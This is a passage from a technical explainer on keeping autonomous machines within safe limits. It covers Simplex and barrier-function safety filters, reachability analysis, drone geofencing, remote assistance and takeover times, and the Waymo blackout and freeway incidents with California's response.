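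The side zones were weaker. The researchers made them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands, which removed that cap. The rover still finished the course, with the zones holding its speed down in places. But one successful run does not make up for the fact that the side protection had relied on a speed cap in the network it was supposed to guard against.

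### Checking the backup's plan at run time

Proving in advance that a backup controller is safe is practical for a pendulum but very difficult for a group of aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof because it checks each of the backup's plans just before the machine might need that plan.

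At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller adds more commands to form a plan that should end in a state the machine can hold forever. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan never breaks a limit, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards the plan and carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

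The machine always has a safe plan to follow because it starts with one stored, and the module replaces a stored plan only with another safe one. Neither controller has to be reliable. If both produce nonsense, the machine finishes the stored plan and stays in that plan's final state.

This suits the delivery robot at the kerb. A plan could pass the check if it ends on the far pavement, but not if it leaves the robot standing in the road. The robot would start to cross only once it had stored a plan for the whole crossing, so if its software failed halfway, it would follow that plan to the other side.

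Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system, which they had extended from two aircraft to many. The check required the aircraft to stay at least 457 metres (1,500 feet) apart horizontally.

| Aircraft | Smallest gap with the networks alone | Smallest gap with the run-time check |
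|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 m | 488 m |
| 4 | 1,628 m | 488 m |
| 15 | Collision | Just over 457 m |

Both versions were safe in the four-aircraft case, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours. The run-time check let them fly almost straight and intervened only as much as needed to maintain the required gap. Enforcing a limit exactly can therefore give the primary controller more freedom than a cautious avoidance rule does.

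In the other case study, 12 simulated robots swapped places across a circle. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All 12 robots arrived, and they never came closer to each other than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. For seven robots with imperfect sensors, the researchers replaced the single simulation with a calculation of every position each robot might reach. The calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

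The aircraft needed much more computing. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking plans for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, assuming each plan covers 60 seconds. But the aircraft chose a new command every two seconds. If a check finished late, the aircraft would safely follow its stored plan, but the primary controller would rarely be in charge. A real system would need faster code or several processors working at once.

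### Correcting a command as little as possible

Both forms of Simplex replace the primary controller's command completely. A passenger on the hospital shuttle would feel the bus drive normally and then suddenly brake hard. A control barrier function is gentler because it changes the command only as much as safety requires.

The designer first writes a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, so the safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. If *h* can never fall once it reaches zero, the machine can never leave. Enforcing this only at the edge would mean a sudden intervention, so the filter limits how fast *h* may fall everywhere in the set:

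dh/dt ≥ −c h

Here *c* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Hobbs and colleagues give a more general version in which any increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero can replace c h. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the primary controller wanted:

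choose *u* to minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −c h

Suppose the shuttle is heading for the edge of its permitted area at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It can brake at *b* = 4 metres per second squared, its commands take half a second to take effect, and its position reading may be wrong by 1 metre. It needs 12.5 metres to brake, travels 5 metres before the brakes respond and must allow 1 metre for the error, so it has to command full braking at least 18.5 metres from the edge.

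To build this into *h*, let *s* be the distance certain to remain when a new command takes effect, which is the measured distance minus 1 metre and minus the distance covered during the delay. If *v* is the speed at that moment, then

h = s − v²/(2b)

The distance *s* shrinks at the rate *v*, and an acceleration *a* changes *v*, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives the greatest acceleration the filter allows:

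a ≤ b (c h/v − 1)

The table uses *c* = 1 per second and a bus that holds 10 metres per second during the delay. Negative accelerations mean braking.

| Measured distance to the edge | h | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 28.5 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 23.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² |
| 18.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

At 23.5 metres, if the primary controller commands braking at 1 metre per second squared, the filter raises it to 2. If the controller commands 3, the filter leaves it unchanged. Simplex would not intervene until 18.5 metres, when it would brake at the full 4. In practice, the filtered bus would have slowed before it got that close. With *c* = 2, the filter would not require any braking until 23.5 metres, so the bus would keep its speed for longer and then brake more sharply.

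The speed term in *h* is essential. If *h* were only the distance to the edge, its rate of change would be −v, which acceleration doesn't change instantly. The condition would then contain no command for the filter to correct.

Hobbs and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation of a vehicle that kept trying to accelerate towards an obstacle. Simplex and the barrier filters let the vehicle use almost the same range of positions and speeds, but the barrier filters intervened slightly earlier and much more smoothly. They also needed more computation and, above all, a suitable *h*. The shuttle's *h* was easy to find because one formula describes its braking. Finding a large safe set is the main difficulty for a machine with many moving parts.

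### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis computes the safe set by working backwards from the states that break a limit. The computer divides positions, speeds and other variables into a grid and marks every state that breaks a limit. It then marks each state from which every available command leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the largest possible safe set, because each has at least one command that keeps the machine in an unmarked state.

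A robot moving along a row of squares shows how the marks spread. Each state combines its speed, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step, with the number of free squares ahead. In each step, the robot can change its speed by at most one and then moves that many squares. At speed 3 it must move at least 2 squares, so the first round marks speed 3 with 0 or 1 free squares. It also marks speed 2 with no free squares. A robot at speed 3 with 2 free squares can slow to 2 and use both squares, but it is then at speed 2 with none left, which is already marked. The second round therefore marks speed 3 with 2 free squares too. A third round finds nothing new, so a robot at speed 3 needs at least 3 free squares. The computer has to look two steps ahead to find the danger with 2.

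If wind or a slippery road may also affect the machine, the computer marks a state as unsafe when, for every command, some possible disturbance leads to a state already marked. The safe set is then smaller, but the machine can stay inside it under any of the disturbances considered.

The grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. Each F-16 in the simulations by Mehmood and colleagues has 16 variables, which would give 10³² states for one aircraft, too many for any computer to store. Engineers therefore use coarser grids, simpler models or methods that find only part of the safe set.

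Auto GCAS avoids the problem by simulating only one manoeuvre, the roll and pull-up. Another manoeuvre might save the aircraft from a few more states, but an onboard computer can check one path quickly, and pilots know what to expect.

Computing a safe region in advance saves processing time during operation but makes the machine more cautious, because the region has to suit every situation and is often much too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides the work between the two stages. Before release, engineers measure how the controller recovers, and the machine later uses those results to build a region suited to its current situation. In tests, a vehicle stayed within 1 metre of its intended path and averaged only one short intervention per run. The calculation took an average of 0.03 milliseconds out of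 a 50-millisecond control period. A safety component has to finish in time even in its slowest case, which here took 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times the average. The researchers want to investigate the difference.

### When the model or the position is wrong

The safety argument depends on the accuracy of the monitor's prediction. Suppose the road is wet and the shuttle can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 4. It now needs 20 metres to stop, plus 5 for the delay. If the monitor still triggers the brakes 18.5 metres from the edge, the shuttle will cross it at about 20 km/h, even though the software has followed its proof exactly.

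Designers can reduce this risk by assuming the worst braking the shuttle is likely to have. They can also reduce how much they need to model by using the method in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which needs an accurate model only of the recovery, not of everything the primary controller might do. For the shuttle, this means measuring its brakes thoroughly on wet, dry and icy roads, which is much easier than modelling how it behaves during every manoeuvre a neural network might command.

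A wrong position estimate has a similar effect. If the shuttle allows for an error of 1 metre and the true error is 4, it can stop 3 metres outside its area while its data show it inside. Simplex offers no protection if the monitor and the backup use the same faulty measurement. Nesti and colleagues kept the camera out of their rover's safety functions because lidar measures distance more reliably, but the rover's monitor, backup and neural network all used the same lidar. They recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults. An independent measurement, such as counting wheel turns since the last known position, would at least reveal a sudden jump in the position estimate.

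### When no safe command is left

A new hazard can put a machine outside its safe set even if its controllers make no mistake. If the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second and a child runs out 8 metres ahead, no command will stop it in time, so none can satisfy the barrier condition. A filter that only reports an error would then leave the shuttle without a command in an emergency. The designer needs to specify a fallback command, which for the shuttle is to brake as hard as possible.

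The black-box method has the same weakness. Its stored plan was safe based on the data the machine had when it checked the plan. If an obstacle has appeared since then, the machine has to check the plan again, and may no longer have a safe one.

A backup may also be too weak. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the backup to have more control authority than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what that controller did. If the shuttle's primary controller could use both the motor and the brakes but its backup could only cut the motor, the backup would have to take over long before the shuttle neared its limit.

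Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If separate components enforce the two limits, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and leave the airspace in the process. A single component that considers both limits might find a climbing turn that satisfies them. They warn that such integration is expensive, whereas separate components are easier to verify one by one. A designer who keeps them separate should make the order of priority explicit. Leaving the permitted airspace for a few seconds is usually better than crashing, but not if there is an airliner just outside it.

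### Too early and too often

Designers can guard against most of these failures with wider margins, but together the margins restrict what the machine can do. If the shuttle allows for braking at only 2.5 metres per second squared and a position error of 4 metres, it has to start braking 29 metres from the edge instead of 18.5. It also can't use a bus stop 3 metres from the edge at any speed, because a 4-metre error could mean it was already outside its area.

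For Auto GCAS, engineers measured how late an intervention has to be to avoid annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. F-16 pilots can also choose a setting for low flying that has smaller safety margins but gives less protection. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that tests of such systems report false alarms and completed tasks along with safety, since a system that often stops needlessly hasn't resolved the conflict between safety and completing tasks.

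Repeated switching is a separate problem. Suppose the shuttle's primary controller keeps commanding a higher speed than its Simplex monitor allows. The backup controller brakes until the shuttle is back in the safe set, the primary controller accelerates, and the backup brakes again. This jolts the passengers and wears out the brakes. Alternating between two controllers can also make some systems unstable, even if either controller alone would keep them stable.

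The usual remedy is to make it harder to switch back than to switch away, as with the shuttle's rain limit. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 did this, but such a wide gap also delays the return to the better controller.

A latched system keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS continues its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and the rover waited for a person after a safety stop. For a spacecraft, waiting for a person may take many hours.

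### How long a controller may try to recover

Some controllers learn to compensate for a fault while the machine is running. For example, if a spacecraft's thruster starts pushing the wrong way, the controller may take time to detect this and reverse its commands. Meanwhile, the spacecraft turns in the wrong direction, as if its controller had failed. A backup that takes over at the first sign of trouble and keeps control will stop the controller before it can compensate.

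Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that a safety shield could suppress a capable learned controller by latching a simulated spacecraft into a safe hold. Within the range of faults covered in training, the learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed the effect of a command and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. A conventional controller that took no account of faults recovered from none.

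Shojaei's solution is a recovery deadline, which gives the controller a limited time to adapt before the shield takes over. The deadline is set by split conformal calibration, the method described earlier for monitors. For example, an engineer who has timed 99 successful recoveries and accepts cutting off 5% of future ones would set the deadline at the 95th shortest time, say 40 seconds. With the deadline, the spacecraft's controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught its failures to recover.

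Such a deadline limits how often the shield interrupts a good recovery, but the spacecraft may not survive the wait. If the craft is turning its antenna away from Earth and will lose contact in 25 seconds, a 40-second deadline is too long, however well the engineer calibrated it. The backup should take over at the deadline or at the last moment when it can still keep the spacecraft safe, whichever comes first.

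Because the deadline relies on conformal calibration, it also becomes less reliable when conditions change. A retrained version of the controller recovered only 57–67% of the time from faults outside the training range. Times recorded for familiar faults may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Adding four times as much data on familiar faults made performance on unfamiliar ones worse, but training on a wider range of faults helped.

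### Hard fences and warnings for drones

All these methods are meant to make the machine unable to cross its limit. DJI, the Chinese company that is the largest manufacturer of small drones, has moved away from that policy. It introduced a geofencing system called GEO in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), a DJI drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user near a restricted area and would not enter it. This is a hard geofence, whereas a soft one gives the warning but lets the pilot decide whether to enter.

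DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps in the United States would show most former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot now gets an alert but can fly on, and is responsible for getting FAA permission. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

The company gave several reasons. A pilot could get automatic FAA approval to fly near an airport in moments but still had to apply to DJI to unlock the drone and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI said these delays especially harmed public safety agencies. Its map also followed international rules for the airspace around airports, which did not always match the FAA's, so the geofence might block a legal flight. And regulators did not require geofencing; they required drones to broadcast an identity signal instead, so that the authorities could find a pilot who broke the rules.

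A hard fence does have these problems, since it enforces every error in its map and blocks a rescue team as firmly as a careless hobbyist. But they don't all justify removing it. DJI could have kept the fence and corrected its map with the FAA data it used for the warnings. It might also have reduced the delay by letting the FAA's automatic approval unlock the drone. But the argument from responsibility, that the pilot should decide, applies even when the map is right and approval is quick.

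DJI also said GEO had always been an educational tool, not a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with software that stops a drone from entering a zone. The company reported "no evidence of increased risk" from the change in Europe, but it published no data with the claim, and in most of those countries the change was less than a year old. A warning can work well for a pilot who doesn't know about a restriction, but it won't stop one who intends to break it or who dismisses alerts out of habit.

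Legal limits have meanwhile become more detailed. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) describes an FAA proposal to let critical facilities apply for restricted airspace, generally from the ground up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and within their property lines. It compares such a zone to a "virtual no trespassing sign". The zone would make the flight illegal but would not stop the drone.

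In a third arrangement, an authorised person can adjust the limits but the software cannot. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a satellite programme in which a human operator sets safety limits inside the runtime assurance component. The satellite's neural network has to work within them. If the network performs badly, the operator can override it with scripted commands.

The delivery robot could use this arrangement for the cycle lane that its operator has put out of bounds. A warning wouldn't help, because the robot has no pilot to read it. With a fence that nobody could open, the robot would have to stay on the dropped kerb while the ambulance crew waited with a stretcher. An assistant could instead open a two-metre stretch of the lane for thirty seconds so that the robot could move aside. Its speed limit and its check for approaching cyclists would stay in force.

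## Bringing people in

The assistant who lets the delivery robot use a stretch of cycle lane has to judge the scene correctly from a screen and answer while the ambulance crew waits. Whether a person can do this depends largely on how much warning the machine gives and how many other machines need help at the same time.

### Advice, remote driving and takeover

In remote assistance, a person off site answers a query from the vehicle or suggests a path, while the vehicle still controls its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, a person off site drives the vehicle over a data link. In a takeover, someone on board takes the controls.

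The difference between remote assistance, remote driving and takeover by the person in the seat matters most when nobody responds. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, uses only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that if an assistant doesn't answer, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A remotely driven vehicle loses its driver when the link fails, so it needs an automatic stop that works without the link. A car that depends on a takeover can call only on the person in the seat, who may not be watching the road.

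Markey put the same questions to six other companies. Waymo replied, in a letter published with Aurora's, that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but the car resolves most of its questions itself before the answer arrives, and it can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice not control* reports a median one-way delay on the link of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

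Such delays matter little for advice but a great deal for remote driving. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres before a remote driver's response to an event on the road can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 16 km/h it travels about 2 metres. Tesla permits remote driving only as a last resort and at low speed. It wrote in its own letter to Markey that an operator can take control only at about 3 km/h or less and can then drive at up to 16 km/h, for example to move a badly placed car without waiting for a recovery crew.

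Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep forward at about 3 km/h, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Without it, outsiders can't calculate whether 70 assistants are enough. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 cars. That may be enough on a normal afternoon but far too few if an emergency makes every car request help at once.

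### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One of these, an analysis of 520 takeover cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

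Drivers of real cars were faster in another dataset in the review, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. These were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

Heavy traffic also slows people's responses. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds. People are therefore likely to respond most slowly in crowded conditions, where the machine may also be most likely to need help.

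The average response time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers, because a few take much longer than the rest. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, but one in 25 needs more than seven. If the car gives seven seconds' warning, 400 cars in 10,000 takeovers will reach the hazard before the driver responds.

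Seven seconds is nevertheless a common choice in experiments. At 120 km/h it corresponds to 233 metres, which is farther than many sensors can see at night. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given seven seconds had a poor understanding of the situation around them, and that this may be too short for most people in real traffic. They propose a warning time made of two parts:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

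The buffer is the warning time left after the driver first touches the controls, when they still have to understand the scene and finish the manoeuvre. Across ten studies, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so most of the warning time comes after the driver responds. A warning can also come too early, since a driver who sees no hazard for half a minute may treat the request as a false alarm.

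Some cars on the road give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in which the request to take over came about half a second before the car left its lane. Few drivers could respond in time unless they had already noticed the problem. The warning is useful as a last reminder, but safety still depends on the driver watching the road all along.

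### Supervisors who respond late

People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, and two fatal crashes in 2024 show the same weakness in ordinary drivers. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that the driver remains responsible for detecting hazards.

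In San Antonio, a Ford using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. Investigators quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* said the data showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the car just before impact. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, and it asked for better detection of distracted drivers and performance standards for the systems. Both requests make sense, because each crash happened only after both the driver and the car failed to respond.

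Two crashes are too few to show how supervising drivers usually behave. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers on real roads, and reviewed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds.

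In 2,031 of these events, the car was still closing on the one ahead when its automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision was lowest after the switch to manual control. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

This shows that danger often peaks just after the machine hands over control, so a car should keep checking for a collision, with its emergency braking ready, for at least several seconds after the driver takes over. The drivers weren't necessarily inattentive. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation disengaged, and even prompt braking takes time to stop a gap from closing.

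### When the assistant is wrong

A remote assistant can respond quickly and still make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus that was loading children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

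The assistant was in Michigan, so the longer delay on links to the Philippines doesn't explain the mistake. Investigators have not yet determined a cause.

Waymo and the other companies told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. The senator's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does for advice on things the car's sensors have left unclear. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can check the path against its sensors. But when a car asks an assistant whether a bus is loading children because it can't tell from its sensors, it has little to check the answer against.

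Designers can protect against such mistakes by requiring more evidence for the riskier answer. A mistaken "yes" in Austin would have kept the car waiting for perhaps a minute, while the mistaken "no" sent it past a group of children. The car could have required a second assistant to confirm the "no", or kept waiting while its camera still detected anything resembling a stop arm. Either precaution would take more of the assistants' time, and although assistants are usually available, they can suddenly all become busy.

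### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But in some cases a car also requests confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to proceed, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says this precaution dates from the company's early deployment and acknowledges that it needed refining for the present scale.

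Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

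The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in those eleven hours. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or other people had to retrieve it. Only 829 cars were in the area, so the figure of roughly 1,600 stalled Waymos counts stops, not cars. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, also mistook stops for cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

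The stops also had various causes. California's definition covers a car that cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that nobody can always tell whether the help was necessary. Waymo's count includes cars held up by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or another stationary vehicle, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

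The city's account focuses on how the stopped cars affected other people. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

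Waymo's 96% figure is consistent with this, because it counts a three-minute stop and a 40-minute stop equally. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car, but they accepted that the company had done badly at answering emergency services.

The hotline failed at the same time as the assistance service, and Waymo attributed the delays on both to the surge in requests from its cars. An operator needs to keep a surge on one service from delaying the other. If the same people handle requests from cars and calls from fire crews, a blackout will keep them busy with cars just when fire crews need them.

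In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane until someone answers might be better classed as level 3, which may rely on a person, than as level 4. The label matters less than the design fault behind it. Waymo's cars had no time limit after which they would stop waiting and get out of the way.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A sensible precaution can immobilise most of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, and each must ask for confirmation after five minutes of driving. Twenty assistants are on duty, and each request takes 30 seconds.

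One assistant answers 120 requests an hour, so the team answers 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute. At first, 160 cars a minute request help, so the line grows by about 120 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. From then on, the assistants are always busy and release 40 cars a minute, so answering all 800 cars once takes 20 minutes.

Each car therefore goes through a 20-minute cycle. It drives for 5 minutes, waits 14.5 minutes for an assistant and spends half a minute getting an answer. At any moment, 200 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer and 580 are stopped in the street, even though no assistant has made a mistake and no car has broken a rule.

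The real queue was far shorter. The example would produce about 2,400 long stops an hour, whereas Waymo recorded 1,593 in eleven hours. But the example uses the mechanism Waymo describes, and it lets us compare remedies.

| Change | Wait per request | Cars waiting | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 minutes | 580 | 200 |
| 40 assistants instead of 20 | 4.5 minutes | 360 | 400 |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 4.5 minutes | 180 | 200 |
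| Each car asks after 10 minutes of driving | 9.5 minutes | 380 | 400 |
| Each car asks after 30 minutes of driving | Almost none | Almost none | About 790 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 360 cars in the street. To keep up with 800 cars, the operator would need at least 73 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If the cars ask for help half as often, the line is still long, but it practically disappears once they ask less often than about every 20 minutes.

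Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask fewer questions. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and with that information the cars there ask about dark signals less often. Under the rule described earlier, a question is worth its delay only if the answer might change the decision. A single dark signal on a working street is unusual, and the car may have misread it. In a known blackout, a dark signal is expected, so confirmation adds much less.

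The flag also removes a human check from every dark junction in the region at once. If assistants had been answering "no" to one request in a hundred, for example because a police officer was directing traffic, the cars would now have to recognise those cases themselves. An operator should examine past answers before dropping the check, and be ready to clear the flag street by street as the lights come back.

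Withdrawing cars early is another good remedy, and in the example it doesn't reduce the number of trips. Twenty assistants can support only 220 cars, 200 driving and 20 getting an answer, so the other 580 add no trips and only obstruct traffic. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals, which should shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

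The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so an answer to a blocked car is useless until the car in front has moved. Suppose a third of the assistants' answers go to cars that can't use them and must request help again. The team then releases only 1,600 cars an hour, and each car's cycle grows from 20 minutes to 30. Smith warns that poor handling of requests can create spiralling delays of this kind. A better system would answer the car at the front first and apply one answer to every car waiting at the same junction for the same reason.

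None of these remedies works if the blackout also disables the mobile network, because neither the answers nor the flag would reach the cars. Each car therefore needs its own time limit. After, say, two minutes without an answer, it could pull over where it would block nobody, as Aurora's lorries are designed to do. Software agents don't block ambulances while they wait for approval, but the same arithmetic applies to their prompts.

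### California's emergency rules

California adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that cover both of the city's complaints, the unanswered calls and the cars in the way. Under the rules, as summarized in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the vehicle and move it by hand. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

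Local emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles for a set time. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. In effect, officials who know about the emergency can temporarily remove the area from the vehicles' operational design domain (ODD) without understanding the software.

The company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but the cars may take longer to do so. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute, under which the manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet". This limit is reasonable because no company can promise to clear a gridlocked street in two minutes. But a fire chief who sends the message needs to know that cars may still be there when the engines arrive.

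The rules would have made a 53-minute hold a clear violation, but they might have helped less on the streets. If officials had closed the whole blackout area, hundreds of cars would have had to leave through dark junctions, and many would have requested confirmation on the way. Those requests could have lengthened the queue that was keeping the cars in place. A closure order works well only if cars can leave without requesting confirmation, so an operator should test it together with the blackout flag.

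### A boundary made of patrol cars

An electronic closure works well for a fire or flood that will last for hours at a known address. Police often set a boundary more quickly, with a raised hand or a parked car, and expect every driver to understand it.

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on the I-280 freeway near San Francisco, slowing and holding back all traffic behind its patrol cars so that others could clear debris from the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that came up to the stopped line, edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers drove into the gap to close it, and the Waymo stayed with the other traffic. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, gives a harsher account, in which the car tried to speed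 past and then to steer around an officer who swerved in front of it.

The Highway Patrol told reporters it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. The new rules would have helped little here. The closed area moved along behind two patrol cars, so a map drawn two minutes earlier would have been wrong, and officers weaving across a freeway can't easily make a phone call.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions by its vehicles". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the order to cars that drove through construction zones. Barmann, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the traffic break was also a reason. Waymo had already recalled its software and left the freeways for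 about two months earlier in the year over construction zones, but the department judged this insufficient. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

Cones, patrol cars and an officer's gestures mark a temporary limit that no database contains, so the car has to recognise them itself. It can behave well in a traffic break without identifying one, because a line of stopped vehicles behind two patrol cars is reason enough to treat any gap as closed until a person confirms that it is open. Waiting there is fairly safe, because the traffic alongside and behind has stopped as well. Asking for confirmation also wouldn't overload the assistants as the dark signals did, since a traffic break affects the few cars in one queue rather than the whole fleet.

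## Verifying the envelope before and after deployment

Engineers can test a robotaxi on hundreds of road closures before release without thinking of one that moves along behind two patrol cars. Verification therefore has to establish that the machine is safe inside its operating envelope, that it notices when it is leaving, and that the envelope matches the conditions where it operates. A good result on one of these is weak evidence for the others. The hospital shuttle might drive faultlessly in light rain, fail to notice when the rain gets heavier, and serve a town that has a cloudburst every week.

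| What engineers need to know | How the shuttle could fail | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe inside the envelope? | It hits a pedestrian in light rain | Formal proof, scenario tests, simulation, crash statistics |
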